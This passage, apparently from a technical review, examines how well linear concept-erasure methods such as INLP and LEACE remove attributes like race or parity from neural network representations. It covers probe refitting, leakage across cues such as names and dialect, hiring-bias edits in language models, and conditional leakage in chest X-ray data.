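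Five kinds of network learned each task: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). All had four layers and 128-dimensional representations. Four random seeds for each combination of network and task gave 60 runs. The attribute to delete was the task's correct answer, such as the current parity.

In each run, Jiang trained a logistic regression probe on one layer, deleted its direction and trained a new probe on the edited vectors. For the transformer on Dyck-2, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. For Mamba on Parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. The two exceptions were both Mamba on Parity, and accuracy dropped substantially in only one of them. When there are more than two possible answers, a probe has several weight vectors,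 and the answer remained readable even after Jiang deleted every direction they span.

These refits undermine a common way of testing whether a network uses an attribute, which is to delete the probe's direction and see whether performance falls. On Dyck-2, the deletion cost networks close to a third of their task accuracy while the refitted probe lost nothing. On Parity and S3, Jiang reports losses of 0 to 4.9%. Taken at face value, the small losses would mean that the networks barely use parity, which is odd because parity is the answer they give. (An appendix to the paper lists losses of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity networks, which do not fit this range. The refitted accuracies do not depend on them.)

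The probe's preference for directions with little variance explains part of this. Jiang's probes were trained on standardised coordinates, each divided by its standard deviation. Converting the weights back to the original coordinates divides each weight by the same standard deviation, which favours coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Parity, the vectors varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction barely changed the vectors, so the resulting loss of 0.02% is not evidence for or against the model using parity.

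A probe can also be most accurate at one layer while deleting its direction does the most damage at another. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Dyck-2, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0%, but deleting its direction there removed only 0.7% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction four layers earlier removed 46%.

### Deleting enough directions

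Jiang then used INLP to delete directions until a new probe performed at chance or 100 directions had been deleted, and measured the relative loss, which is the fraction of the network's above-chance accuracy that disappeared. A relative loss of 1 means that the network's accuracy fell to chance. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows averages over four seeds. Chance is 0.5 for Parity and 0.167 for S3.

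| Task and network | Directions deleted | Refitted probe's accuracy | Relative loss | Relative loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
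| S3, Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S3, LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| S3, GRU | 100 | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

Nine of the ten combinations lost between 0.78 and 0.98, while random deletions caused losses of at most 0.039. The networks therefore depend heavily on the directions from which the answer can be read, even though deleting one direction made it seem that they did not.

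A probe could sometimes still read the answer after the deletions. In seven of the ten combinations, at least one run reached the limit of 100 deleted directions with the probe still above chance. In the clearest case, the LSTM on Parity, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, even though the network had lost 97% of its above-chance performance. The rest of the network was frozen and had learned to use the deleted directions, whereas a new probe could learn to use the remaining ones.

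In one run of Mamba on Parity, by contrast, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 0.514. Parity was no longer linearly readable at that layer, but the network still answered as accurately as before. A nonlinear trace of parity could explain this, though Jiang did not establish that it does.

On Dyck-2, every combination reached the limit. Deleting any 100 of the 128 dimensions does a lot of damage, so Jiang compared the networks after 32 deletions. The transformer had lost 0.83 and the two Mamba models 0.56 and 0.67, compared with less than 0.04 when random directions were deleted. The LSTM and GRU lost 0.28 and 0.14 even from random deletions, which makes their results harder to interpret.

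Erasure was even harder in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, and allowed up to 256 deletions. Across two tasks and four seeds, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. On Parity, Pythia lost 0.71 of its above-chance task accuracy and Mamba lost 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when random directions were deleted, but the results varied widely between seeds. Because the erasure was incomplete, Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure.

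### When the deletion removes something else

Each extra round of INLP may also remove information unrelated to the attribute. In amnesic probing experiments on BERT, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to delete six linguistic properties from vectors with 768 dimensions. Removing coarse parts of speech took 264 directions, fine-grained ones 585, and a word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence 738. After this last deletion, BERT predicted 7% of words correctly, but it predicted only 12% correctly after the deletion of 738 random directions. A second version of the test hid the words BERT had to predict. There, INLP's count of deleted directions for grammatical relations reached 820, more than the number of dimensions in the vectors. The INLP and random deletions both gave 4.7% accuracy because they left no information in the vectors.

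Elazar and colleagues were aware of this risk and added a second control. They restored the deleted property by giving the model the correct label for each word as an extra input, then retrained its output layer. If INLP had removed only that property, accuracy should recover. With coarse parts of speech, it recovered to 97.3%, above its level before the deletion. With grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information too. Retraining the output layer also improves accuracy somewhat by itself, so the test is slightly too easy to pass.

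Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give a reason to expect such collateral damage even from the first deletion. In their ideal case, one set of coordinates holds only the attribute and predicts it perfectly, and another holds only what the main task needs. They prove that a probe trained to maximise its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest points, may use the task coordinates even though they can't improve its accuracy. If those coordinates also happen to separate the groups among the nearest points, giving them some weight widens the margin.

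Kumar and colleagues give an example with one coordinate for profession, one for gender, and a fair classifier that uses only the first. To add numbers to their example, suppose the gender probe has weights (0.6, 0.8), and two people who differ only in gender have the vectors (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Deleting the probe's direction changes these to (−0.16, 0.12) and (0.8, −0.6), which mixes gender into the profession coordinate. If the profession classifier is frozen and checks whether that coordinate is positive, it now classifies the two people differently, so the edit has made it unfair. Kumar and colleagues prove that further projections cannot undo this mixing, and that enough of them can destroy all the information in the vectors.

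They tested this with classifiers built not to use the attribute, each trained only on examples with the same value of it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP should have had no effect on this classifier. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated deletion reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The accuracy of tweet classifiers, with the author's gender or race as the attribute, fell below 60%. An experimenter who took such a drop as evidence that a classifier used the attribute would have been wrong.

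Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues used sentence length as the attribute, which let them change it and measure the effect on the classifier's predictions. When the task and the attribute agreed in 80% of examples, performance began to fall after about seven deletions. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any deletions.

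Comparing INLP with deleting random directions would not expose this error, because random directions are not correlated with the attribute. Restoring the attribute's correct value after deletion might expose it, because that value cannot fully replace lost information about the task.

In the reply about GPT-2, Ravfogel accepted that INLP and RLACE detect correlations, cannot identify causes, and can find the wrong subspace in constructed cases. But Ravfogel maintained that the methods work in practice and saw no direct connection between this critique and the GPT-2 puzzle. INLP needs many directions even on the data used to fit it, so the puzzle isn't a failure to generalise. For readability, Ravfogel seems right that the critique and the puzzle are not directly connected. In the example with δ = (1, 3), deleting the probe's direction still leaves an AUROC of 0.73, even though no task is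 involved and nothing is correlated with the attribute.

The critique does apply to erasers that use the mean difference, δ. Suppose 80% of one racial group and 20% of the other are qualified, and each vector has one coordinate for qualification and one for race, both coded as +1 or −1. Then δ = (1.2, 2), where 1.2 is the difference in qualification. Deleting δ makes race linearly unreadable on this data, but it also alters the information about qualification in the vectors. Fel and colleagues' claim that δ is the pattern of the attribute holds only if the attribute varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate δ. They met this condition by showing the same 64 birds on both backgrounds, so that the birds cancelled out of the difference. The equivalent for the CV model is to use each CV twice, changing only the name. Qualifications then cancel out of δ, and so does every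 other cue to race in the CV, including the college and the dialect.

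## Erasers fitted on one kind of cue and tested on another

Cross-channel leakage can occur when an eraser is fitted on pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. Those pairs contain no information about how a college or a dialect shifts the representation, so race may stay readable in CVs that signal it through college or dialect.

### What erasing names leaves of a dialect cue

Let δ_A be the mean difference that names produce and δ_B the one that dialect produces. Mean projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of δ_A from each vector. If the researcher fits either of them on names and M is the matrix of the edit, then

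Mδ_A = 0 and Mδ_B = δ_B − tδ_A

where t is a number that depends on the method. Whatever t is, Mδ_B is zero only if δ_B is a multiple of δ_A. Otherwise the two dialect groups still have different average representations after the edit, and a linear probe trained on dialect CVs can beat a constant guess.

Suppose names shift the representation by (2, 0) and dialect shifts it by (1, 1). Within each group, the two coordinates vary independently with a variance of 1. An eraser fitted on names deletes the first coordinate. The table shows how well the best linear probe does when trained separately for each cue.

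| Cue in the CVs | Shift before | AUROC before | Shift after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | (2, 0) | 0.92 | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Dialect | (1, 1) | 0.84 | (0, 1) | 0.76 |

A researcher who checks this eraser only on names will find that it works perfectly.

Mean projection leaves a fraction sin θ of the length of δ_B, where θ is the angle between the two shifts. In this example, that fraction is 71%. Even when the shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, 44% of the length remains. If the dialect shift had an original length of 4, that remainder would give an AUROC of 0.89. LEACE would not help, since it preserves the same information as mean projection.

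An eraser that deletes many directions is more likely to remove δ_B, because it removes δ_B completely if δ_B lies in the deleted subspace. But deleting k random directions from a d-dimensional space removes, on average, a fraction k/d of any vector's squared length, so large deletions also remove part of everything else.

### Cues that always agree in the fitting data

Fitting the eraser on CVs that contain several cues at once may seem safer. For example, if the vector h = (y, y) holds race once from the name and once from the college, deleting the mean difference direction (1, 1) removes both copies.

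Suppose the employer starts anonymising CVs, so that the name coordinate is always 0 and the vector is (0, y). The same edit turns this into (−y/2, y/2), from which anyone can still read race without error. The eraser removes the sum of the two coordinates but keeps their difference. That difference was always zero in the fitting data, so the data contained no evidence that it could carry race.

The same thing happens with noise. Suppose every CV used for fitting has both a name cue and a dialect cue, and their shifts add up, so δ is (3, 1). Deleting that direction leaves (0.2, −0.6) of the name shift and (−0.2, 0.6) of the dialect shift. These remainders cancel in CVs with both cues, giving an AUROC of 0.50, but not in CVs with only one cue, where the AUROC is 0.67.

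Some evidence suggests that shifts roughly add up. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, put cues such as cultural references and hobbies into conversations with five language models and then asked for film recommendations. They could largely reconstruct the internal shift that two kinds of cue produced together from the shifts each produced alone. Each pair signalled two different attributes, such as race and gender, so this is only indirect evidence about two cues for the same attribute. The recommendations, however, changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes.

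### Leakage and decisions

To see how leakage affects decisions, suppose the later layers score each candidate by g·h. Dialect changes the score by g·δ_B before the edit and by g·Mδ_B after it.

With g = (1, 0), the model uses only the coordinate that the eraser deletes. In the names and dialect example, dialect changes the score by 1 before the edit and by 0 after it, so the decision no longer depends on dialect. A probe can still predict race from dialect with an AUROC of 0.76.

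With g = (1, −1), dialect has no effect on the score before the edit, because its effects through the two coordinates cancel. After the edit, dialect lowers the score by 1. An eraser fitted on names can therefore create a bias against people who write in a dialect.

### A race subspace found from names

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested whether an edit learned from names carries over to other prompts. They asked two small language models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, to admit or reject applicants to 20 universities and to hire or reject applicants for 40 jobs. Each profile had three qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or white.

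Their bias score measures how much a model's four decisions on the same profile vary when only the race changes. It is the standard deviation of those decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100, so it can range from 0 to 50. Gemma scored 13.5 on admissions. Telling it not to discriminate raised the score to 19.6.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for a "race subspace" in Gemma's vectors with a method called distributed alignment search:

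1. Take two profiles with different names and qualifications.
2. At one layer, take the part of the first profile's vector that lies in a candidate subspace and replace it with the same part of the second profile's vector.
3. Check whether the model now gives the decision it would have given if the first applicant had the second applicant's name.
4. Adjust the subspace so that this happens more often.

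They chose 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. At the best layer, the swap produced the expected admissions decision 85% of the time. Because the search is trained on decisions made after a name is changed, it may also pick up other things that names suggest, such as gender or social class.

Race averaging takes the vector at the last token of the prompt and replaces the part inside the subspace with its average over all races. Race projection sets that part to zero. On admissions, averaging cut the bias score from 13.5 to 5.8, and projection cut it to 2.6. On hiring, with a subspace fitted to hiring, averaging cut the score from 8.6 to 5.3. Projection cut it to 0, but only because Gemma rejected every applicant, so the bias score has to be read alongside the acceptance rate.

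To test transfer, Nguyen and Tan took the subspace they had found using names in the admissions task and applied it to hiring, to admissions with the profile laid out as a bulleted list, and to profiles that stated the applicant's race but gave no name. They compared the edits with deleting a random 500-dimensional subspace and with replacing the whole vector with its average. The table shows Gemma's bias score, with the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points in brackets.

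| Setting | No edit | Race averaging | Race projection | Random projection | Full averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, names | 7.3 | 2.7 (+4) | 12.2 (−56) | 4.0 (+6) | 20.7 (−38) |
| Bulleted list, names | 9.5 | 3.1 (−37) | 0.0 (−41) | 6.5 (+23) | 15.2 (−8) |
| Stated race | 22.3 | 4.8 (+21) | 28.9 (−2) | 23.0 (−5) | 5.1 (+16) |

The best result was in hiring, where averaging cut the bias by 63% and hardly changed the acceptance rate. But the random projection cut it by 46%, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race.

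On the bulleted list, averaging lowered the bias score mainly by making Gemma reject almost everyone. When race was stated, projection made the bias worse. Averaging cut it from 22.3 to 4.8, but this is weak evidence of success because averaging the entire vector did nearly as well. The closest comparison would be averaging a random 500-dimensional subspace, which neither baseline does.

When names signalled race, Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. When the profile stated race, it admitted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants. If both cues shifted the representation in the same direction, and later layers responded to it roughly linearly, both cues should have favored the same group. The reversal suggests that stated race affects Gemma's decisions at least partly through other directions. Deleting the name subspace could then remove a component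 that had been offsetting the effect of stated race, as in the example with g = (1, −1). That would explain the rise to 28.9, though Nguyen and Tan did not test it.

Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. A subspace fitted on stated race and tested on names cut the bias score from 12.0 to 4.4 with averaging, while a random projection raised it to 17.4 and full averaging to 20.7. The acceptance rate rose by 12 points. A subspace fitted on bulleted lists also worked to some extent on ordinary text, where it cut the score from 10.9 to 6.4, compared with 7.3 for full averaging.

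This asymmetry would be surprising if each cue had a single direction, because erasing either direction would leave the same fraction of the other, sin θ, where θ is the angle between them. Subspaces with hundreds of dimensions don't have this symmetry. The subspace fitted on stated race may contain most of the one fitted on names, plus many directions outside it.

The results for LLaMA were weaker. Even on the original admissions task, averaging cut the score only from 14.2 to 9.6, and on hiring it raised the score from 26.8 to 37.8. None of the transfers worked. The stated-race result for LLaMA is somewhat suspect because the acceptance rates printed for it are identical in every row to those for the original task with names.

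### Directions from names that reduced a college bias

Karvonen and Marks got a much more encouraging result. They derived their race and gender directions from synthetic data in which names indicated the group, so the college listed on their anonymised CVs was a cue the edit had not been fitted on.

Affine concept editing moves each vector to a neutral midpoint along a direction. Ordinary projection moves the vector to zero along that direction, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. If the two groups' average positions are 9 and 11, projection moves both to 0, while affine editing moves both to 10. The two edits differ by a constant shift, so a refitted probe can recover the same amount of information after either. The shift matters for later layers, though, because the researcher leaves them unchanged. In early trials, setting the position to zero worked on two of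 the four models Karvonen and Marks edited but badly damaged the two Gemma-3 models.

The table shows the gap in interview rates, in percentage points, between candidates from historically Black colleges and candidates from the other colleges. Each figure is an average over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate.

| Model | Gap before the edit | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.3 in favour of Black candidates | 0.3 in favour of Black candidates |
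| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 in favour of Black candidates | 2.1 in favour of white candidates |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 in favour of Black candidates | 1.0 in favour of Black candidates |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 in favour of Black candidates | 1.0 in favour of white candidates |

The gap shrank by between 61% and 87% in all four models. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. In a simpler hiring prompt, where the models had shown almost no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. This is strong evidence that names and colleges influence these models' decisions partly through the same directions.

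Results varied around the averages, and with one of the instructions the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured white candidates by 4.5 points. The edit also raised the model's overall interview rate in the college test from about 54% to 69%, so it did more than close the gap between the groups.

Karvonen and Marks's appendices list the results for each model and instruction but don't compare the edit with deleting random directions. This omission matters less than it would for a 500-dimensional edit, because deleting two random directions out of several thousand would probably do very little. Still, they made the edit at every layer and token, so small effects could accumulate. The test also used only four colleges, so it doesn't show how well the edit would work for dialect, hobbies or other cues.

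### Why the two studies disagree

Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 and 3 billion. Larger models may be better at inferring race from different cues and may represent it more uniformly. Shan and Mueller found that Gemma-2-9B identified race from names with 94.9% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for Gemma-2-2B. Size is therefore a plausible explanation, but neither hiring study varied size while keeping the method fixed.

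The models also come from different generations and have different biases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models for racial bias in hiring and found that earlier models favoured white-sounding names, later ones favoured names associated with minorities, and the bias then moved towards zero. The paper suggests that changes in post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds to users, caused these shifts. Nguyen and Tan's Gemma favoured white names, while all of Karvonen and Marks's models favoured Black candidates. This is a guess, but post-training might have taught the newer models to respond to race as a category, whatever the cue, which would help an edit transfer between cues.

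The location of the edit probably matters too. Nguyen and Tan edited a single vector, at layer 11 of 18, so later layers can still attend to the unedited tokens that state the applicant's race and recover it from them. Editing every token at every layer prevents this. But the single edit worked reasonably well on the task it was fitted to, where later layers could have attended to the name in the same way, so its location can't be the whole explanation.

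The way each study found its directions may matter more. Choosing a 500-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space means setting about 774,000 free parameters. Nguyen and Tan had 2,000 training pairs, each with a yes-or-no target. They found that smaller subspaces reduced bias better but needed more training examples. A mean difference in a space of that size has only 2,048 numbers, and averaging over many examples cancels much of the noise.

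The bulleted-list test supports this explanation, because the edit stopped working when only the layout changed and the cue was still a name. A subspace that fails after a layout change would probably have failed on stated race too, even if Gemma represented names and stated race in the same way. The stated-race result is therefore weaker evidence for cross-channel leakage than it first appears.

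The disagreement is also partly about baselines. Without the comparison to full averaging, Nguyen and Tan could have reported that a subspace found from names cut the bias from stated race by 78%, similar to what Karvonen and Marks found for colleges. Karvonen and Marks's result seems unlikely to have the same explanation, because their edit leaves most of each vector unchanged, but they did not run the comparison that would rule it out.

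Both studies measured decisions, and neither trained a new probe on the edited vectors. Race may therefore still be readable from the second cue even where the bias nearly disappeared, as in the example with g = (1, 0). *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a mismatch between vectors and decisions without any erasure. It varied the names on 111 CVs and measured how far the models' vectors pointed along a direction associated with expertise. This measure differed by race and gender, and adding the direction to the vectors changed hiring decisions, but the groups' hiring rates did not differ significantly. A direct test of leakage would fit the eraser without one channel, then train a new probe on that channel.

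### Transfer from names to job stereotypes

Shan and Mueller tested a different kind of transfer, from recognising race in names to assigning races to professions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of a model's vectors as a combination of a few active features from a large set. In each layer, they found the 100 features that most affected the model's answers about names, switched them off, and then tested the model on professions.

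The 34.2% fall in racial skew is an average across jobs with very different results. Skew here is the KL divergence from an even split between races, which is 0 when the model assigns all races equally often. It fell by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers, but rose by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. An edit based on names can therefore reduce a bias overall while making it worse for particular jobs.

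The choice of features also mattered. When Shan and Mueller instead switched off only the features that also correlated with the racial labels, the skew could rise by more than 95%, even though those features might be expected to represent race most purely. Many of the features in the successful edit responded to formal language and technical terms rather than to explicit mentions of a group. The edit may have worked by removing a stereotype about who uses such language, which would explain why the model could still recognise race from names.

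### Different cues for one group have different effects

If every cue for race shifted the representation in the same direction, the cues should also change a model's answers in similar ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race by stating it, giving the user's first name, rewriting the question in African-American English, or adding an earlier conversation with a user from the group. The models were LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

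For each question, they measured how much the cue changed the answer. They then calculated how strongly these changes correlated between cues for the same racial group.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| African-American English and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

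Even the 0.84 may overstate the agreement, because names and stated race both appeared in a short note about the user before the question, and some of the agreement could come from the note itself. The changes depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled. Changes for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while changes for one racial group correlated at only 0.66 across different kinds of cue.

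This made conclusions about bias unreliable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed a gap favouring Black users and another showed a gap favouring white users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. In 32.4% of cases, a test with a single cue would have given a different direction for the racial gap than most cues did.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. LLaMA identified Black users in 99.4% of cases when the prompt stated their race, but in only 14.5% when the cue was dialect and 4.7% to 11.2% when it was a name. OLMo never identified a user as Black based on dialect, yet its answers differed more by dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have been responding to the grammar or the level of formality without representing either as related to race. An eraser that perfectly removed the concept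 of race from OLMo could therefore leave this bias in place.

These results are about answers, so they don't give the angle between any two shifts inside a model. The cues also differ in more than race. Dialect changes the wording of the whole question, and it was compared with Standard American English, which is not a specifically white way of writing. Some of what a probe detects in δ_B may therefore be style. This makes little difference to a hospital or employer that wants to keep race private, because someone who receives the vectors can use style to infer race.

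Fitting an edit on the cue that causes the problem is more promising. Yan and colleagues averaged the shift that a set of conversational cues produced in the model's internal representations, then projected it out while the model wrote its recommendations. This could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. But when a conversation contained cues for two attributes, they could remove one attribute's influence and preserve the other's only in some models and for some attributes.

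### Fitting an eraser on text instead of labels

An eraser can also learn from many cues at once, without labels for the attribute. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed H-SAL, a version of SAL that does this. They used Stack Exchange answers and users' short descriptions of themselves, which may mention a place, an employer or a degree and so give clues to several attributes.

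H-SAL follows the same steps as SAL but replaces the attribute label with a vector computed from the user's description, so it deletes the k directions along which the answer's representation varies most with the description.

This works only if the description is informative enough. Suppose an attribute has correlation a with a direction in the answer's representation and correlation b with a direction in the description. In the simplest case of a bound that Shao and colleagues derive, the correlation between the two directions is then at least

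ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = b = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.62, so H-SAL has a clear signal to find. The bound falls slightly below zero when a = b = 0.7, so the answer and the description could be uncorrelated even if each reveals the attribute fairly well.

To test the method, Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on the edited vectors from three language models to predict whether an answer was helpful. No user appeared in both the training and the test data. For each group of users, they calculated the share of the group's helpful answers that the classifier recognised. They measured unfairness as twice the standard deviation of these shares across groups. The table gives this measure in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

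| Attribute and community | No edit | 50 random directions | SAL, with labels | H-SAL, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

H-SAL often matched or beat the version that used labels, though not for every attribute. Shao and colleagues suggest that a description contains many related cues that a label summarizes only coarsely. Someone's country, for example, might show in place names, employers and style, and an eraser fitted on descriptions can cover more of these cues.

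The comparison does not isolate that advantage, because H-SAL deleted 50 directions and SAL deleted fewer. A label with five countries gives SAL at most four directions to delete. Deleting 50 random directions was not enough, but H-SAL might do less well if it deleted as few directions as SAL. H-SAL also reduced accuracy more than SAL did. For country on the Mathematics site, accuracy at predicting helpfulness fell from 61.0% to 57.1% with H-SAL and to 60.9% with SAL.

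Shao and colleagues measured the gap in the classifier's decisions and did not test whether a new probe could still read country or gender from the edited answers. Fitting one eraser on more cues also does not guarantee that the attribute becomes unreadable through each of them, since the fit can equalise the overall averages and still leave differences within each group.

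## Why one fit over all cues can fail within each group

If an eraser fitted on CVs that signal race through names doesn't remove the signal carried by dialect, one eraser can be fitted on both kinds of CV together. A probe trained on only one kind can still predict race afterwards, even though no linear probe can predict it across the whole sample.

### Pooling names and dialect

The shifts are the same as before, (2, 0) for names and (1, 1) for dialect, and each coordinate has a variance of 1. Half of the CVs in the fitting sample signal race through a name and half through dialect, with the same racial mix in both halves. The pooled mean difference is the average of the two shifts, (1.5, 0.5). This points in the same direction as (3, 1), the mean difference when every CV contained both cues, so deleting that direction leaves the same remainder of each shift as before.

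The remainders, each 0.63 long, cancel in the pooled average, so a linear probe trained on all the CVs does no better than a constant guess. A probe trained only on the name CVs reaches an AUROC of 0.67, and so does one trained only on the dialect CVs. Unlike in the earlier case, the leak is already in the data used to fit the eraser.

A classifier can infer which cue a CV contains if the vector encodes it. Suppose a third coordinate is +1 for name CVs and −1 for dialect CVs. Multiplying it by the remaining race coordinate gives a score that varies with race in the same direction for both kinds of CV, and a nonlinear classifier can learn that product.

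The shares can differ. The table shows how well the best linear probe does on each kind of CV after a pooled fit.

| Share of name CVs | Pooled mean difference | AUROC, name CVs | AUROC, dialect CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 90% | (1.9, 0.1) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 50% | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10% | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The remainders, weighted by each cue's share of the CVs, must add up to zero, so the rarer cue has the longer remainder. A researcher therefore gains almost nothing by adding a few dialect CVs to a large collection of name CVs.

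Deleting both shifts works, but it means removing two directions instead of one. That leaves nothing in this two-dimensional example, though it removes very little from a space with 768 dimensions. The researcher also has to know which CVs contain which cue, because the pooled averages don't show the two shifts separately.

### Where the remainder comes from

The pooled fit is a case of what He and colleagues call conditional leakage, which means that Z stays readable among inputs with the same value of another label, W. In the CV example, W is the kind of cue. In their main example, Z is the presence of a chest tube and W is the diagnosis of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The law of total covariance splits the quantity that LEACE removes into three parts:

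Cov(h, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

- q is the share of inputs with W = 1.
- c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between h and Z among inputs with W = 0 and with W = 1. Each lies along the mean difference within that group.
- ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of inputs with Z = 1 in those two groups.
- μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' average representations.

The first two terms capture the information the representation contains about Z once W is known. The third arises because the representation contains information about W, and W is informative about Z. In the pooled CVs, the racial mix doesn't depend on the cue, so ρ₁ = ρ₀ and the third term is zero. The other two add up to a multiple of (1.5, 0.5). A global eraser, one fitted without regard to W, makes this sum zero but can leave both terms nonzero.

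He and colleagues prove that LEACE always leaves some linear signal in at least one group if c₀ and c₁ are both nonzero and not parallel. LEACE maps only the vectors on a single line to zero, so it can't remove both c₀ and c₁. The result holds even if W and Z are not associated.

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed an early remedy for this problem in their INLP paper. In each round, they trained the gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession, so that the deleted directions would capture gender differences within professions. After 300 such rounds on BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and the classifier's overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. These figures measure only the profession classifier, so they don't show whether a new probe could still predict gender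 among nurses.

### A conflict between two kinds of guardedness

When W and Z are associated, the third term creates a harder problem. Suppose an eraser has made Cov(h′, Z) zero. Writing the same law for the edited vectors and rearranging it gives

(1 − q)c₀′ + qc₁′ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁′ − μ₀′)

If the edited vectors still have different averages for the two values of W, the right-hand side isn't zero, so at least one of c₀′ and c₁′ must be nonzero. An edit therefore can't make Z linearly unreadable both overall and within each group while keeping a linear signal about W.

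Experts marked collapsed lungs and chest tubes on the 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital used by He and colleagues. Of the images with a tube, 88% also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A perfect diagnostic score, equal to 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would therefore average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, even though the gap of 0.77 comes entirely from the diagnosis. One way to close the gap is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77.

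| Collapsed lung | Chest tube | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.23 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | −0.77 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

Both groups now average 0.11. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a lower score now indicates a tube, whereas the original score gave no indication of one. The new score also detects collapsed lungs less well, because treated patients with a collapsed lung now score only slightly higher than patients with neither condition.

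He and colleagues use this to estimate how much guardedness lowers the AUROC. Let β be the gap of 0.77. Suppose scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the score separates the diagnoses equally well with and without tubes. If the diagnosis alone lets the score rank treated collapsed lungs above images with neither condition with an AUROC of Φ(x), guardedness reduces this to Φ((1 − β)x). An AUROC of 0.89 would then fall to 0.61.

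The conflict comes from the aim of global erasure, so a better method can't avoid it. SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between h and W, must leave a linear signal about Z within at least one group when W and Z are associated. He et al. prove a similar result for full independence. If W and Z are associated, and the edited vectors are independent of Z but still contain information about W, then the vectors must contain information about Z once W is known.

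### TC-LEACE

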